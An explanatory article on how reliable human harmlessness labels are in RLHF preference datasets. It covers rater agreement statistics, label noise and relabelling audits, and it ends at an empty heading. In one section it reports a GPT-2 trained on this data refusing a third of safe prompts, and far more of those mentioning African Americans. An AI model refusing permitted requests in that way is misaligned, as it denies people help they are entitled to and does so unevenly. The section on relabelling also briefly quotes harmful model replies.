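# Reliability of human harmlessness labels and rater disagreement in preference datasets

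## What is a harmlessness label, and how is agreement measured?

Companies often teach AI chat assistants which responses to avoid through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the company trains the assistant to write responses that the second model scores highly. When people compare the responses for harm, each choice produces a harmlessness comparison, which is a record that a person, the rater, found one of two responses to the same conversation more harmful than the other. A collection of these records is a preference dataset.

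The assistant learns about harm from this procedure only through those choices. If a second person would often choose differently on the same pair, the choices are a less reliable guide to what people consider harmful. Measuring how often that happens takes some work, because usually only one person judges each pair.

### One label, from click to reward

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described how it built such a dataset in two papers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) covers the whole dataset and the training that followed. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) covers the part about harm. The models involved are long obsolete, but the papers describe the protocol in enough detail to follow a single label from start to finish.

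Anthropic collected its harmlessness labels from crowdworkers in the United States, most of whom found the job on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The job was red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output. Each worker wrote a short description of the planned attack and then opened a conversation, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery. At each turn, the interface displayed two responses from the model, the worker picked the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. Five conversations made up one task, for which Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers between $7.50 and $9.50.

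Although the aim was a harmless assistant, Bai and colleagues asked workers to choose the more harmful response, because this fit the attacker's goal of pushing the model further into bad behaviour. In early trials, workers had been asked to attack the model but pick the least harmful response, and some got confused and recorded the wrong choice. Choosing the worse response steered every conversation towards more harmful behaviour, so the data contained few examples of a model handling a hostile conversation well. Bai and colleagues recommended that others collect the better response instead.

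Workers received no definition of "harmful". Ganguli and colleagues considered the concept too complex and subjective to define, so they left it to each rater. Bai and colleagues hoped that a large and varied set of intuitive judgments would be about as useful, for the same effort, as a smaller set with more checking. The one partial exception was a Slack message to a favoured group of workers, which suggested asking the model for important information and treating factual errors in the answer as harmful. Some raters may therefore have counted confident falsehoods as harmful while others did not.

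The worker chose a response and indicated how strong the preference was. Bai and colleagues discarded every comparison with the weakest preference rating and weighted the rest equally, so a response that appalled the rater counts the same as one that was moderately worse. This filter removes only the close calls that the single rater recognised as close.

After filtering, the base dataset held 42,000 red-teaming comparisons and 44,000 helpfulness comparisons. The helpfulness comparisons came from a parallel task in which workers asked for ordinary help and chose the better response. Two later rounds of collection added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 red-teaming comparisons, so almost all the data on harm comes from the base dataset.

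Roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data as a whole. The red-team attacks came from a somewhat larger group. Ganguli and colleagues counted 324 workers, about 50 of whom made some 80% of the attacks. Bai and colleagues chose which workers to keep mainly by the sophistication and variety of their conversations, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well. They did not select workers for how well their labels agreed with other workers' labels.

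Agreement can hardly be measured from the dataset itself, because the person holding the conversation labels each pair and nobody else labels it. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, point out that the major public preference datasets carry either one annotator's label per item or a single label that merges several. To learn how reliable such labels are, other people have to relabel a sample.

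Bai and colleagues tried to check the quality of their raters' labels. The standard approach uses a gold set, a small number of items that researchers label carefully and slip into every rater's work. This suited open-ended conversations badly because each worker was writing different ones and the models kept changing. They also had workers review each other's conversations, but the agreement scores were misleading. Choosing between responses became harder as conversations grew more sophisticated, so workers who took on difficult topics often scored lower than those who kept to easy ones. That left a check after the fact on about 320 comparisons, a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness, in which Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers reread 1,000 attack transcripts, but asked them whether the attack had succeeded,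 not which of two responses was worse.

The label's next stop is the reward model. This is a model that reads a conversation and a response and returns a single number, the score. (Anthropic's papers call it a preference model.) Raters never supply such numbers, only choices, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

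Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two responses, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

For harmlessness data, the training program first flips the rater's choice, so the response the rater did not pick becomes the preferred one. It then adjusts the reward model to make these preferences as probable as possible by minimising the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to each preference. If the model already scores the milder response two points higher, a label that agrees adds 0.13 to the loss, and a label that disagrees adds 2.13, about seventeen times as much. A wrong click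 therefore pushes the model strongly toward the wrong ranking when it had ranked the pair correctly.

In the last step the reward model takes the rater's place. The assistant writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. Bai and colleagues used the score directly as the reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the original model:

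$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{PM}} - \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}$$

The drift measure $D_{\text{KL}}$ typically stayed below 100 and λ was 0.001, so the penalty rarely reached a tenth of a point and the reward was effectively the score. The training used 137,000 prompts from the dataset and 369,000 that a language model generated. The judgments of a few dozen people therefore shaped the responses to about half a million prompts, most of which no rater had seen.

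Bai and colleagues checked the reward model's scores against the raters' choices. When the model predicted that people would prefer one response with a given probability, they preferred it at close to that rate, though a model trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together was slightly under-confident. This is good evidence that the reward model had learned to predict the crowdworkers' choices, but it doesn't show whether those choices were good.

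### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Its weakness is that it includes agreement by chance. Two raters who each label pairs of responses by tossing a coin will agree half the time. Chance agreement is even higher when one label is much more common than the other, as is usually the case in safety work.

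Suppose two raters each mark the same 100 responses as safe or unsafe. Each marks 90 as safe, and they agree on 90 of the 100.

| | Rater 2: safe | Rater 2: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1: safe** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| **Rater 1: unsafe** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

If two raters each labeled 90% of items "safe" and 10% "unsafe" at random, both would say "safe" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both would say "unsafe" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. For raters who use the labels in these proportions, an agreement rate of 90% is therefore only 8 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 18.

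Cohen's kappa, the standard correction for two raters, is that fraction. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means the raters agree less often than chance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, in which values above 0.6 are acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong. These two raters therefore fall short, even though they agree on nine items in ten. The cut-offs are conventions, and James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures, that not all researchers accept them.

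If the same raters had called half the items unsafe and still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.8. Statisticians call this sensitivity to an uneven mix of labels the kappa paradox, and some distrust kappa when one label dominates. *Counting on Consensus* describes an alternative, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For the table above, AC1 is 0.88, double the kappa. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a comparison of AI graders, reports the plain agreement rate alongside the corrected figures because of the same paradox.

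Still, the low kappa in the example partly reflects real disagreement. Of the ten responses the first rater called unsafe, the second called five safe. This matters to anyone using the labels to catch unsafe responses, but the 90% agreement figure doesn't show it.

Harmlessness comparisons mostly avoid the problem of lopsided labels. The rater chooses between two responses, and if neither rater favours one side of the screen, chance agreement is near 50%. Kappa is then twice the agreement rate minus one, so 75% agreement gives a kappa of 0.5. The problem returns when raters judge single responses as safe or unsafe, so kappas from the two kinds of task aren't directly comparable.

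Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. Each item's score is the share of rater pairs that chose the same label. If three raters split two against one, only one of the three pairs matches, so the item scores 1/3. The average score over all items replaces $p_o$. To get $p_e$, each label's share of all ratings is squared, and the squares are added. The rest of the formula stays the same. Every item needs the same number of ratings, which crowdsourced data often lacks.

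Krippendorff's alpha copes with gaps, and also with scales. It works from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ the disagreement that chance would produce. For plain categories, two labels either match or they don't. For ratings on a scale, the analyst can use the squared difference instead, so that a 3 against a 4 counts as a small disagreement and a 0 against a 4 as a large one. On the 100 responses in the table, alpha is 0.45, practically the same as kappa.

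All these statistics measure whether raters are consistent with each other, which, as James stresses, does not show that they are measuring the right thing. Raters who follow an oversimplified or slanted guideline can agree almost perfectly. Tight deadlines can also raise agreement, because hurried raters rely on the same superficial cues.

### Noise, bias and genuine disagreement

A low agreement figure has several possible causes, and they call for different repairs.

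*Label noise* consists of labels that the rater would not stand by on reflection, or that break the instruction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a dataset in which some people had unknowingly rated the same exchange more than once. The user wrote "Hello" and the model offered to help. One rater scored this exchange 10, then 50, then 100, which does not reflect a considered view of it.

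*Systematic bias* is error in a consistent direction. Bai and colleagues noticed that their crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken web links. If most raters are impressed by a link and few click on it, hiring more raters won't correct the mistake.

*Genuine disagreement* occurs when raters who each apply a stable standard give different labels. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of comparisons that several people labelled independently, gives the example of a user who asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response rejects the idea, and the other lists some ways. A rater who considers all physical discipline cruel and a rater who considers a light tap normal training can both follow the instructions attentively and still choose different responses.

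A developer can reduce random labeling mistakes by paying for more raters. If each rater independently mislabels 20% of items, a majority vote of three is wrong on about 10% of items, and a vote of five on about 6%. Extra votes don't correct a bias that all the raters share. When raters genuinely disagree, the vote reliably identifies the majority view, but statistics can't settle whether that view should determine the label.

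The same agreement rate can result from rater mistakes or from differing standards. Two raters who each independently make mistakes 20% of the time will agree on 68% of items (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If nobody makes mistakes on a set of comparisons, but 80% of the population holds one standard and 20% the opposite, two raters drawn at random will also agree 68% of the time. A bias that everybody shares pushes agreement up towards 100%.

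Separating them takes extra evidence. Giving the same rater the same item twice reveals noise, and a gold set can reveal shared bias if the people who made it don't share that bias. But Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who consistently reads "harmful" in an unusual way will pass every consistency check. Asking raters how they understood the question addresses this problem.

The categories also overlap in real data. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) split each labelling error into parts due to the item, the rater, and the moment, such as tiredness or distraction. For tasks where each rater can have their own valid answer, they no longer count the rater's part as error. Averaging also doesn't always cancel out noise. In a set of harm ratings on a 100-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the raters scored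 content about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. If that pattern holds elsewhere, including inconsistent raters makes the average rating more lenient as well as less precise.

A reward model trained in the usual way cannot distinguish labels given by mistake from labels that reflect a real difference of opinion. If 80% of the labels for a certain kind of pair favour one response, the Bradley–Terry formula fits best with a reward gap of about 1.4 points, whatever the reason for the other 20%. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces this to the formula's assumption that differences between annotators are random variation around one shared scale of quality. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that two-way choices alone cannot reveal which types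 of annotator are in the pool, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

In practice, reward models do worse than the formula suggests. When Zhang and colleagues trained several and tested them on pairs where raters had split, the models favoured one response by nearly as wide a margin as on pairs where raters had agreed. Training on every vote instead of the majority label did not fix this. An assistant trained on such scores gets nearly as much reward for taking a side on a contested question as for getting a clear one right.

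One way to address this is written-rule grading, which replaces the rater's own standard with an explicit policy or list of principles. A person or an AI grader (a language model doing the rater's job) scores each response against these rules, which can cover details such as whether a refusal lectures the user. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends policy-specific guidelines and labels for individual rules where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

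## How often do people agree on which response is more harmful?

The best-known figure is the 63% agreement that Bai and colleagues found between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers. Most of the comparisons behind it were probably about helpfulness, though people often quote it as a measure of harmlessness labels. In two later studies, crowdworkers asked specifically about harm agreed 61% and 67% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

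Other studies of harm report much higher agreement. Much of the difference comes from how they ask the question and which responses they ask about.

### What the 63% measures

The 320 or so comparisons in Anthropic's check came from a test set drawn from 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, so a random sample would include only about 100 on harmlessness. With that mix, the average agreement of 63% could mean about 70% agreement on harmlessness if agreement on helpfulness was 60%, or only about 54% if it was 67%.

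The sample is also small, so the figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way from random sampling alone. Bai and colleagues suspected that they had drawn a poor sample, because their reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choices several percentage points less accurately on that sample than on the full test set.

Even at face value, 63% agreement doesn't reveal how often the crowdworkers were wrong. If the researchers' choices are correct by definition, the crowdworkers were right 63% of the time. But researchers misjudge things too. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, and each side finds it with the same probability $p$, independently of the other. The two sides then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

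$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.63 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.755$$

On this reading, each side is right about three times in four. Rater accuracy affects how much a developer gains by paying for extra labels. If three raters err independently, their majority vote is right on 69% of comparisons when each is 63% accurate, and on 85% when each is 75.5% accurate.

Bai and colleagues also found that their largest reward model, trained on more than 100,000 of the crowdworkers' choices, matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Training on many labels averages out random mistakes but preserves shared habits, so at least some of the disagreement was probably random error. But the advantage was slight, either because the model had learned imperfectly or because the crowdworkers shared some habits of judgment that the researchers did not.

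Bai and colleagues called their 63% agreement rate between crowdworkers and researchers poor compared with similar projects. One of these was InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group agreed 77.3% of the time. Those raters judged general quality, and OpenAI compared them with each other, while Anthropic compared crowdworkers with researchers, who may have understood the task differently.

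### Asking crowdworkers about harm alone

The most direct measurements come from Peking University. For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had 70 crowdworkers judge answers that Alpaca-7B, a small open model, gave to provocative questions, most of them from Anthropic's red-teaming data. Each worker checked an answer against 14 categories of harm and marked it unsafe if any applied. Workers then ranked the answers to each question separately for harmlessness and helpfulness.

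The workers agreed on which of two answers was more harmless only 60.91% of the time, and on which was more helpful 62.39% of the time. They agreed more often, 81.68% of the time, on whether a single answer was safe. The gap between the safety and harmlessness judgments remains after correcting for chance. About 55% of the safety labels were "unsafe", so chance agreement on that label is about 51%, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.63. Chance agreement on the harmlessness ranking is 50%, which gives a kappa of about 0.22.

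The guidelines help explain why the ranking was so much harder. Workers had to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one, so the safety labels settled the order when a pair contained one of each. Most of the disagreement therefore probably arose when both answers were safe or both were unsafe. To rank two safe answers, workers had to decide which did more to defuse a dangerous question. The guidelines counted a flat refusal as safe and an answer that added advice, facts or moral guidance as safer, but two people can easily differ over how much a paragraph of advice adds.

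*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used the same procedure and tested an alternative. When crowdworkers judged safety and helpfulness separately, they agreed 66.53% of the time on safety and 69.00% on helpfulness. When a single overall preference replaced the two questions, on responses from the same round of training, agreement fell to 61.65%. Quality inspectors accepted at least 90% of the labels they sampled under the separate questions, but fewer than 80% under the single one.

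In an example from the same paper, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, and the other gives a full answer. Two raters can agree on which response is more harmful and which is more helpful but still prefer different responses overall, because they weigh harm against helpfulness differently. Anthropic avoided this problem in its red-teaming task by asking only about harm.

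BeaverTails and Safe RLHF used nearly the same method, yet their agreement figures for harm differ by almost six points, about as much as agreement fell when Dai and colleagues merged the questions. Such a gap between two separate studies is therefore weak evidence that one group of raters was better than the other. If every pair had a right answer and raters erred independently, these figures would mean each rater was right between 73% and 79% of the time.

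### Why other studies report different figures

Raters have more ways to disagree on a finer scale. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers reread 1,000 attack transcripts and score the success of each attack from 0 to 4. Fleiss's kappa was 0.32 across four ratings, the three reviewers' and the attacker's own. When they reduced the scores to yes (3 or 4) and no (anything lower), kappa rose to 0.49. Fleiss's kappa ignores the order of the labels, so on the five-point scale it counted even scores one point apart as full disagreements.

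Leaving out the attackers raised the kappa for yes-or-no judgments to 0.55. The attackers knew what they were trying to achieve and may have wanted to believe they had succeeded. If the reviewers judged about 35% of attacks successful, the rate attackers reported across the whole dataset, a kappa of 0.55 corresponds to raw agreement of about 80%. Ganguli and colleagues still described agreement on the task as poor to fair.

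Agreement depends as much on the mix of responses as on the scale. Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, reported a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.799, one of the highest figures for judgments of harm. They sent 726 hostile prompts, half of them with images, to four models. Seventeen trained raters then scored the 2,904 responses from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), with a short description of each level. Although the raters and scale were the same for every model, alpha for individual models ranged from 0.818 for GPT-4o to 0.534 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

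This is partly due to the formula. Alpha falls when the responses are all alike, because chance alone would then produce little disagreement. Suppose raters are equally precise on two sets of responses, and their scores for the same response typically have a variance of 0.4. If the first set's scores have an overall variance of 2.0, because some responses are very harmful and others harmless, alpha is 1 − 0.4/2.0 = 0.8. If nearly every response in the second set is harmless and the overall variance is only 0.8, alpha is 0.5.

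Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most resistant of the four models to the attacks, and Van Doren and Ford attribute its low alpha to its frequent outright refusals. More than half of the disagreements about its responses were over whether a response was a complete refusal or a harmless reply, which has little to do with harm. But the share of harmful responses does not fully explain the differences in agreement. GPT-4o also resisted most attacks and had the highest alpha, while Pixtral 12B, the most vulnerable model, had an alpha of only 0.689, partly because raters disagreed about how to grade the worst responses.

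In pairwise comparisons, agreement depends on how far apart the two responses are. If raters choose as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, two of them agree 50% of the time when the responses have equal scores, 61% when the scores are one point apart, 79% at two points and 91% at three. A developer can therefore raise the agreement rate by including more pairs with large score gaps, without improving the raters. An agreement rate of 66.5% could arise if a third of the pairs were obvious to everybody and raters chose at random on the rest.

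In comparisons collected during a live conversation, one response is unlikely to be much more harmful than the other, since both answer the same message and often come from the same model. Pairs that researchers write to illustrate a point should be easier to judge. Anthropic had written such a set to test models for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and Bai and colleagues cite a result from Google's Pathways project in which people chose the intended answer 75% of the time.

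Some kinds of harm are also harder to recognise than others. In *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (2021), crowdworkers judged whether chatbot replies were unsafe. Kappa was 0.50 for replies that offended the user, 0.36 for biased opinions and 0.24 for replies that overlooked a risk to the user. Raters can see an insult in the text, but they have to think of a danger themselves to notice that a warning is missing. The overall kappa was only 0.37, although the workers had detailed guidelines with examples, had to pass test questions and earned about $25 an hour.

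People seem to agree about equally often whether they score responses individually or choose between them. Developers have often preferred pairwise choices because they believe people make them more consistently. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this on 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dataset, half of them from the harmlessness part. Thirty-three graduate students scored each response from 1 to 5 and, on another occasion, chose the better response or declared a tie. Two students judged each pair. Their scores implied the same preference 54% of the time (kappa 0.38), and their direct choices matched 59% of the time (kappa 0.40).

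The format did change which labels they gave. A student's scores implied the same preference as that student's direct choice only 60% of the time, barely more often than two different students made the same choice. Most of these mismatches involved a tie in one format, and reversals made up only 12% of cases. Still, few of the pairs that sharply divided the students in one format did so in the other. Disagreement therefore depends partly on the format as well as on how difficult the pair is, and a developer who uses one format to find "ambiguous" items may miss some that another would reveal. The students judged "quality", which the instructions left undefined, so the result applies to harm only indirectly.

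Dsouza and Kovatchev also removed the 13% of pairs on which the two students' choices were furthest apart, and kappa for the remaining choices rose from 0.40 to 0.64. Such a rise is almost unavoidable when researchers remove items because raters disagreed about them. The remaining data may be easier to train on, but the higher kappa doesn't show that people agree more about the kind of response a developer will meet in practice.

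### Training raters to agree

Training can greatly increase agreement, at least between crowdworkers and the people who train them. In the first two weeks of the BeaverTails project, the researchers rejected every batch of labels from their contractor. The two teams disagreed about what makes a reply to a harmful question harmless, how far factual errors count as harm, and how an assistant should handle subjects such as gun control. Over two months, agreement between the crowdworkers and the researchers rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. Ji and colleagues attributed much of the improvement to breaking the judgment into a series of yes-or-no questions about particular harms.

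That improvement probably shows up mainly in the safety labels. If two workers each match the researchers on 90% of yes-or-no questions and err independently, they should match each other on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), which is almost exactly the 81.68% that the project reported for the safety label. Agreement on the harmlessness ranking was 61%, far too low to fit a 90% match with the researchers.

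Workers may also have learned to reproduce the researchers' opinions along with the definitions. Ji and colleagues set the acceptance threshold at 90% partly because they saw that requiring perfect agreement could introduce more of the research team's biases.

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) took the yes-or-no approach further. Two native speakers for each language judged responses to hostile prompts, using written rules and worked examples they had agreed on beforehand. For harmful instructions, they asked whether the response contained steps someone could act on, and for political manipulation, whether it contained made-up statements attributed to real politicians. Raters can check such points in the text without deciding how harmful the response is overall. The models also misunderstood many of the prompts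 in Yoruba, and an incoherent reply to a request for dangerous instructions is easy for any rater to judge.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a later dataset paper from Peking University, reports some of the highest raw agreement figures. Its 28 crowdworkers agreed with researchers 83.8% of the time and with the quality control team 85.1% of the time. GPT-4 first suggested labels to the crowdworkers, with explanations, and later screened their finished work. People then checked samples of the batches that passed. Workers could also withdraw items that depended on personal taste, needed expert knowledge or contained nearly identical answers. The resulting labels may well be better, but the percentages do not show how often people reach the same judgment independently.

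### Which figures can be compared

| Study | What people judged | Who judged, and how much | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Choice between two responses, helpfulness and harm mixed | Researchers against crowdworkers, about 320 pairs | 63% |
| Ji and colleagues, BeaverTails | More harmless of two answers | 70 crowdworkers, 361,903 comparisons | 60.91% |
| Ji and colleagues, BeaverTails | One answer, safe or unsafe | Same crowdworkers, 99,734 answers | 81.68% |
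| Dai and colleagues | Safety, asked separately | Crowdworkers, first training round | 66.53% |
| Dai and colleagues | One overall preference | Crowdworkers, responses from the same round | 61.65% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Better of two responses, general use | Two groups of raters | 72.6% and 77.3% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Higher quality of two responses, ties allowed | 33 students, 720 pairs | 59%, kappa 0.40 |
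| Ji and colleagues, PKU-SafeRLHF | Labels made with GPT-4's suggestions | Crowdworkers against researchers | 83.8% |
| Ganguli and colleagues | Success of an attack, whole conversation | Three reviewers, with or without the attacker, 1,000 conversations | Kappa 0.32 to 0.55 |
| *On the Safety of Conversational Models* | One reply, safe or unsafe | Crowdworkers, about 5,700 replies | Kappa 0.37 |
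| Van Doren and Ford | Harm of one response, 1 to 5 | 17 trained raters, 2,904 responses | Alpha 0.799 |

The last column doesn't give a fair ranking of these studies, because a raw percentage and a kappa are on different scales, and even two raw percentages can have different chance levels. Dsouza and Kovatchev let their students declare a tie. Two people guessing at random match less often with three possible answers than with two, so their 59% is a somewhat better result than 59% on a forced choice. The PKU-SafeRLHF percentages aren't comparable with figures from people who worked unaided. Raters can also reach an alpha of 0.8 when scoring single responses and still agree poorly on pairs, because they can easily tell a bomb recipe from a refusal but may struggle to choose between two refusals.

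Comparisons within a single study are more reliable because the raters and the material stay largely the same. They show that raters agree more when they are asked about harm and helpfulness separately, and that giving a yes-or-no judgment of one response is easier than ranking two.

The only agreement rates left for harmlessness comparisons of the kind that train reward models are 60.91% from BeaverTails and 66.53% from Safe RLHF. Both come from the same university, and the raters for both worked from written guidelines and a list of 14 harms. The workers who built Anthropic's dataset had neither a definition of harm nor a list of harms, so they may well have agreed less often.

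## How many of the labels are errors?

Nobody can count the wrong labels directly because no harmlessness dataset records the correct ones. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference datasets, therefore scores each method by the models trained on the cleaned data. The agreement rates in BeaverTails and Safe RLHF imply that 21% to 27% of labels are wrong, but only if none of the disagreement reflects genuine differences of opinion and raters share no errors.

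Researchers have tried three more direct methods: labelling the data again, having software flag suspicious labels, and looking for people who contradict themselves. Their figures vary from 4% to 55%, largely because the methods count different things as errors.

### Labelling the data again

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited Anthropic's dataset by hand. They read 400 conversations to see what kinds of response the raters preferred, then sorted a random tenth of the 42,000 preferred responses in the harmlessness data into three categories.

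Only 11.8% of the responses were acceptable, with the assistant declining for safety reasons or explaining what was wrong with the request. When a user called old people a burden on society, for example, the assistant replied that this sounded unfair and offered to talk about it. Another 44.5% were unhelpful, and harmless only because the model produced nonsense, repeated the question or did not understand it. The remaining 43.7% were harmful. In one, a user wanted to pay an undocumented worker off the books, and the assistant offered to help, then recommended places to buy a slave.

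The audit shows how seldom the model offered raters a good response. None of these shares is an error rate, because a rater who picked a harmful response over a worse one chose correctly. The problem also appears outside Anthropic's data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to find pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one. Only 16% of the pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF qualified, and the rest failed mostly because the preferred response was also unsafe. In Anthropic's data, only 8% qualified, and the rest failed mostly because the rejected response was also safe.

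GPT-4o-mini labelled 6.6% of the preferred responses in the Anthropic pairs unsafe, while the human auditors labelled 43.7% of those they reviewed harmful. The two samples may differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the result depends heavily on who does the relabelling. The auditors, who were the paper's authors, also disagreed with each other. Each response had one auditor, and when they labelled 400 responses a second time, kappa was 0.50. With categories of these sizes, chance agreement is about 40%, so two auditors agreed on roughly 70% of responses. In one disagreement, an auditor found a lukewarm answer about the Black Lives Matter movement acceptable, and another found it harmful.

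Correctly labeled comparisons can still teach a model unwanted behavior. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models on the helpfulness data alone and on the full dataset. With the full dataset, GPT-2 refused 61% of unsafe prompts, up from almost none, but it also refused 34% of safe ones. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its outputs, often in an apology for not understanding the question. Raters had preferred this kind of failure to a toxic reply. GPT-2 also refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans, compared with 30% of those that mentioned young people.

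### Flagging errors by algorithm

Relabelling by hand is slow, so Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, looked for labels that differ from those of similar texts. Their software turns each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts lie close together. They assume that a text and its nearest neighbours share the same true label, so any disagreement must come from labelling error. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, two neighbours will have the same label 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so an observed match rate of 82% implies an error rate of 10%. Comparing neighbours three at a time lets them estimate separately how often safe texts are marked unsafe and how often unsafe texts are marked safe.

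The software flagged 15.1% of the labels in Anthropic's harmlessness data and 12.4% in its red-teaming data, compared with 7.0% in BeaverTails and 4.5% in Safe RLHF. It flagged an average of 6.2% across eleven datasets, seven of which were built from public internet comments. People checked only some of the flagged labels.

The assumption about neighbours can lead the software to flag correct labels or miss wrong ones. A refusal to explain how to hack a website and an actual explanation share much of their vocabulary, so the software may treat them as neighbours and flag a correct label. If raters mislabel a whole type of text in the same way, the neighbours' labels all match and the software flags nothing, so the method can detect label noise but not systematic bias.

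The method needs a safe or unsafe label for each conversation, but the raters for Anthropic's harmlessness data only chose between two responses. One error that Zhu and colleagues list is a conversation marked harmless in which the assistant gives advice on drugging a stranger. If that response was the less harmful of the two, the rater made no mistake. This may partly explain why the estimate for Anthropic's data is two to three times as high as for the Peking University datasets, whose raters labeled single responses.

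In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) ran eight reward models on Anthropic's unaltered comparisons. All eight ranked near the top of RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. For 25.8% of the comparisons, three or fewer models favoured the response the rater had preferred. The share was 39% for harmlessness and 21% for helpfulness.

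The 39% is weaker evidence than it looks, because if all eight models chose at random, three or fewer would side with the rater 36% of the time. Unanimous opposition is stronger evidence. The whole committee opposed the rater on 8% of the harmlessness comparisons, and random choices would produce that on only 0.4%. Even a unanimous committee can be wrong, because its members learned from other preference datasets, which have errors of their own, and models with similar training can share a bias. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not match what people prefer.

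To find out what caused the disagreements, Yeh and colleagues had three people relabel 160 comparisons and explain their choices. These raters could also answer that both responses were good or that both were bad. The researchers identified six sources of unreliability from the explanations. The table gives each source's share of the cases they examined.

| Source of unreliability | Whole committee opposed the original label | New raters called both responses bad | New raters disagreed |
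|---|---|---|---|
| Original rater made a mistake | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Question is a matter of taste | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Raters use different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Raters set different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both responses are harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both responses are false or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Only the first source is plainly an error by the rater. The whole committee opposed 7.1% of the labels in the full dataset. Judging from a few dozen comparisons, at most 64% of those are clear mistakes, or about 4.6% of all labels. Labels outside that group may also be mistaken. When both responses were bad in the same way, the original interface forced raters to choose arbitrarily, however careful they were.

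Yeh and colleagues then reversed the labels that all eight models disagreed with and dropped the harmlessness comparisons with little support. They trained one model on the cleaned data and another on the original. GPT-4o rated the first model's responses at least as good as the second's on 77% of 100 test prompts. This result doesn't show that each reversed label was wrong, because GPT-4o and the committee may rate the same features highly.

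### Asking the same person twice

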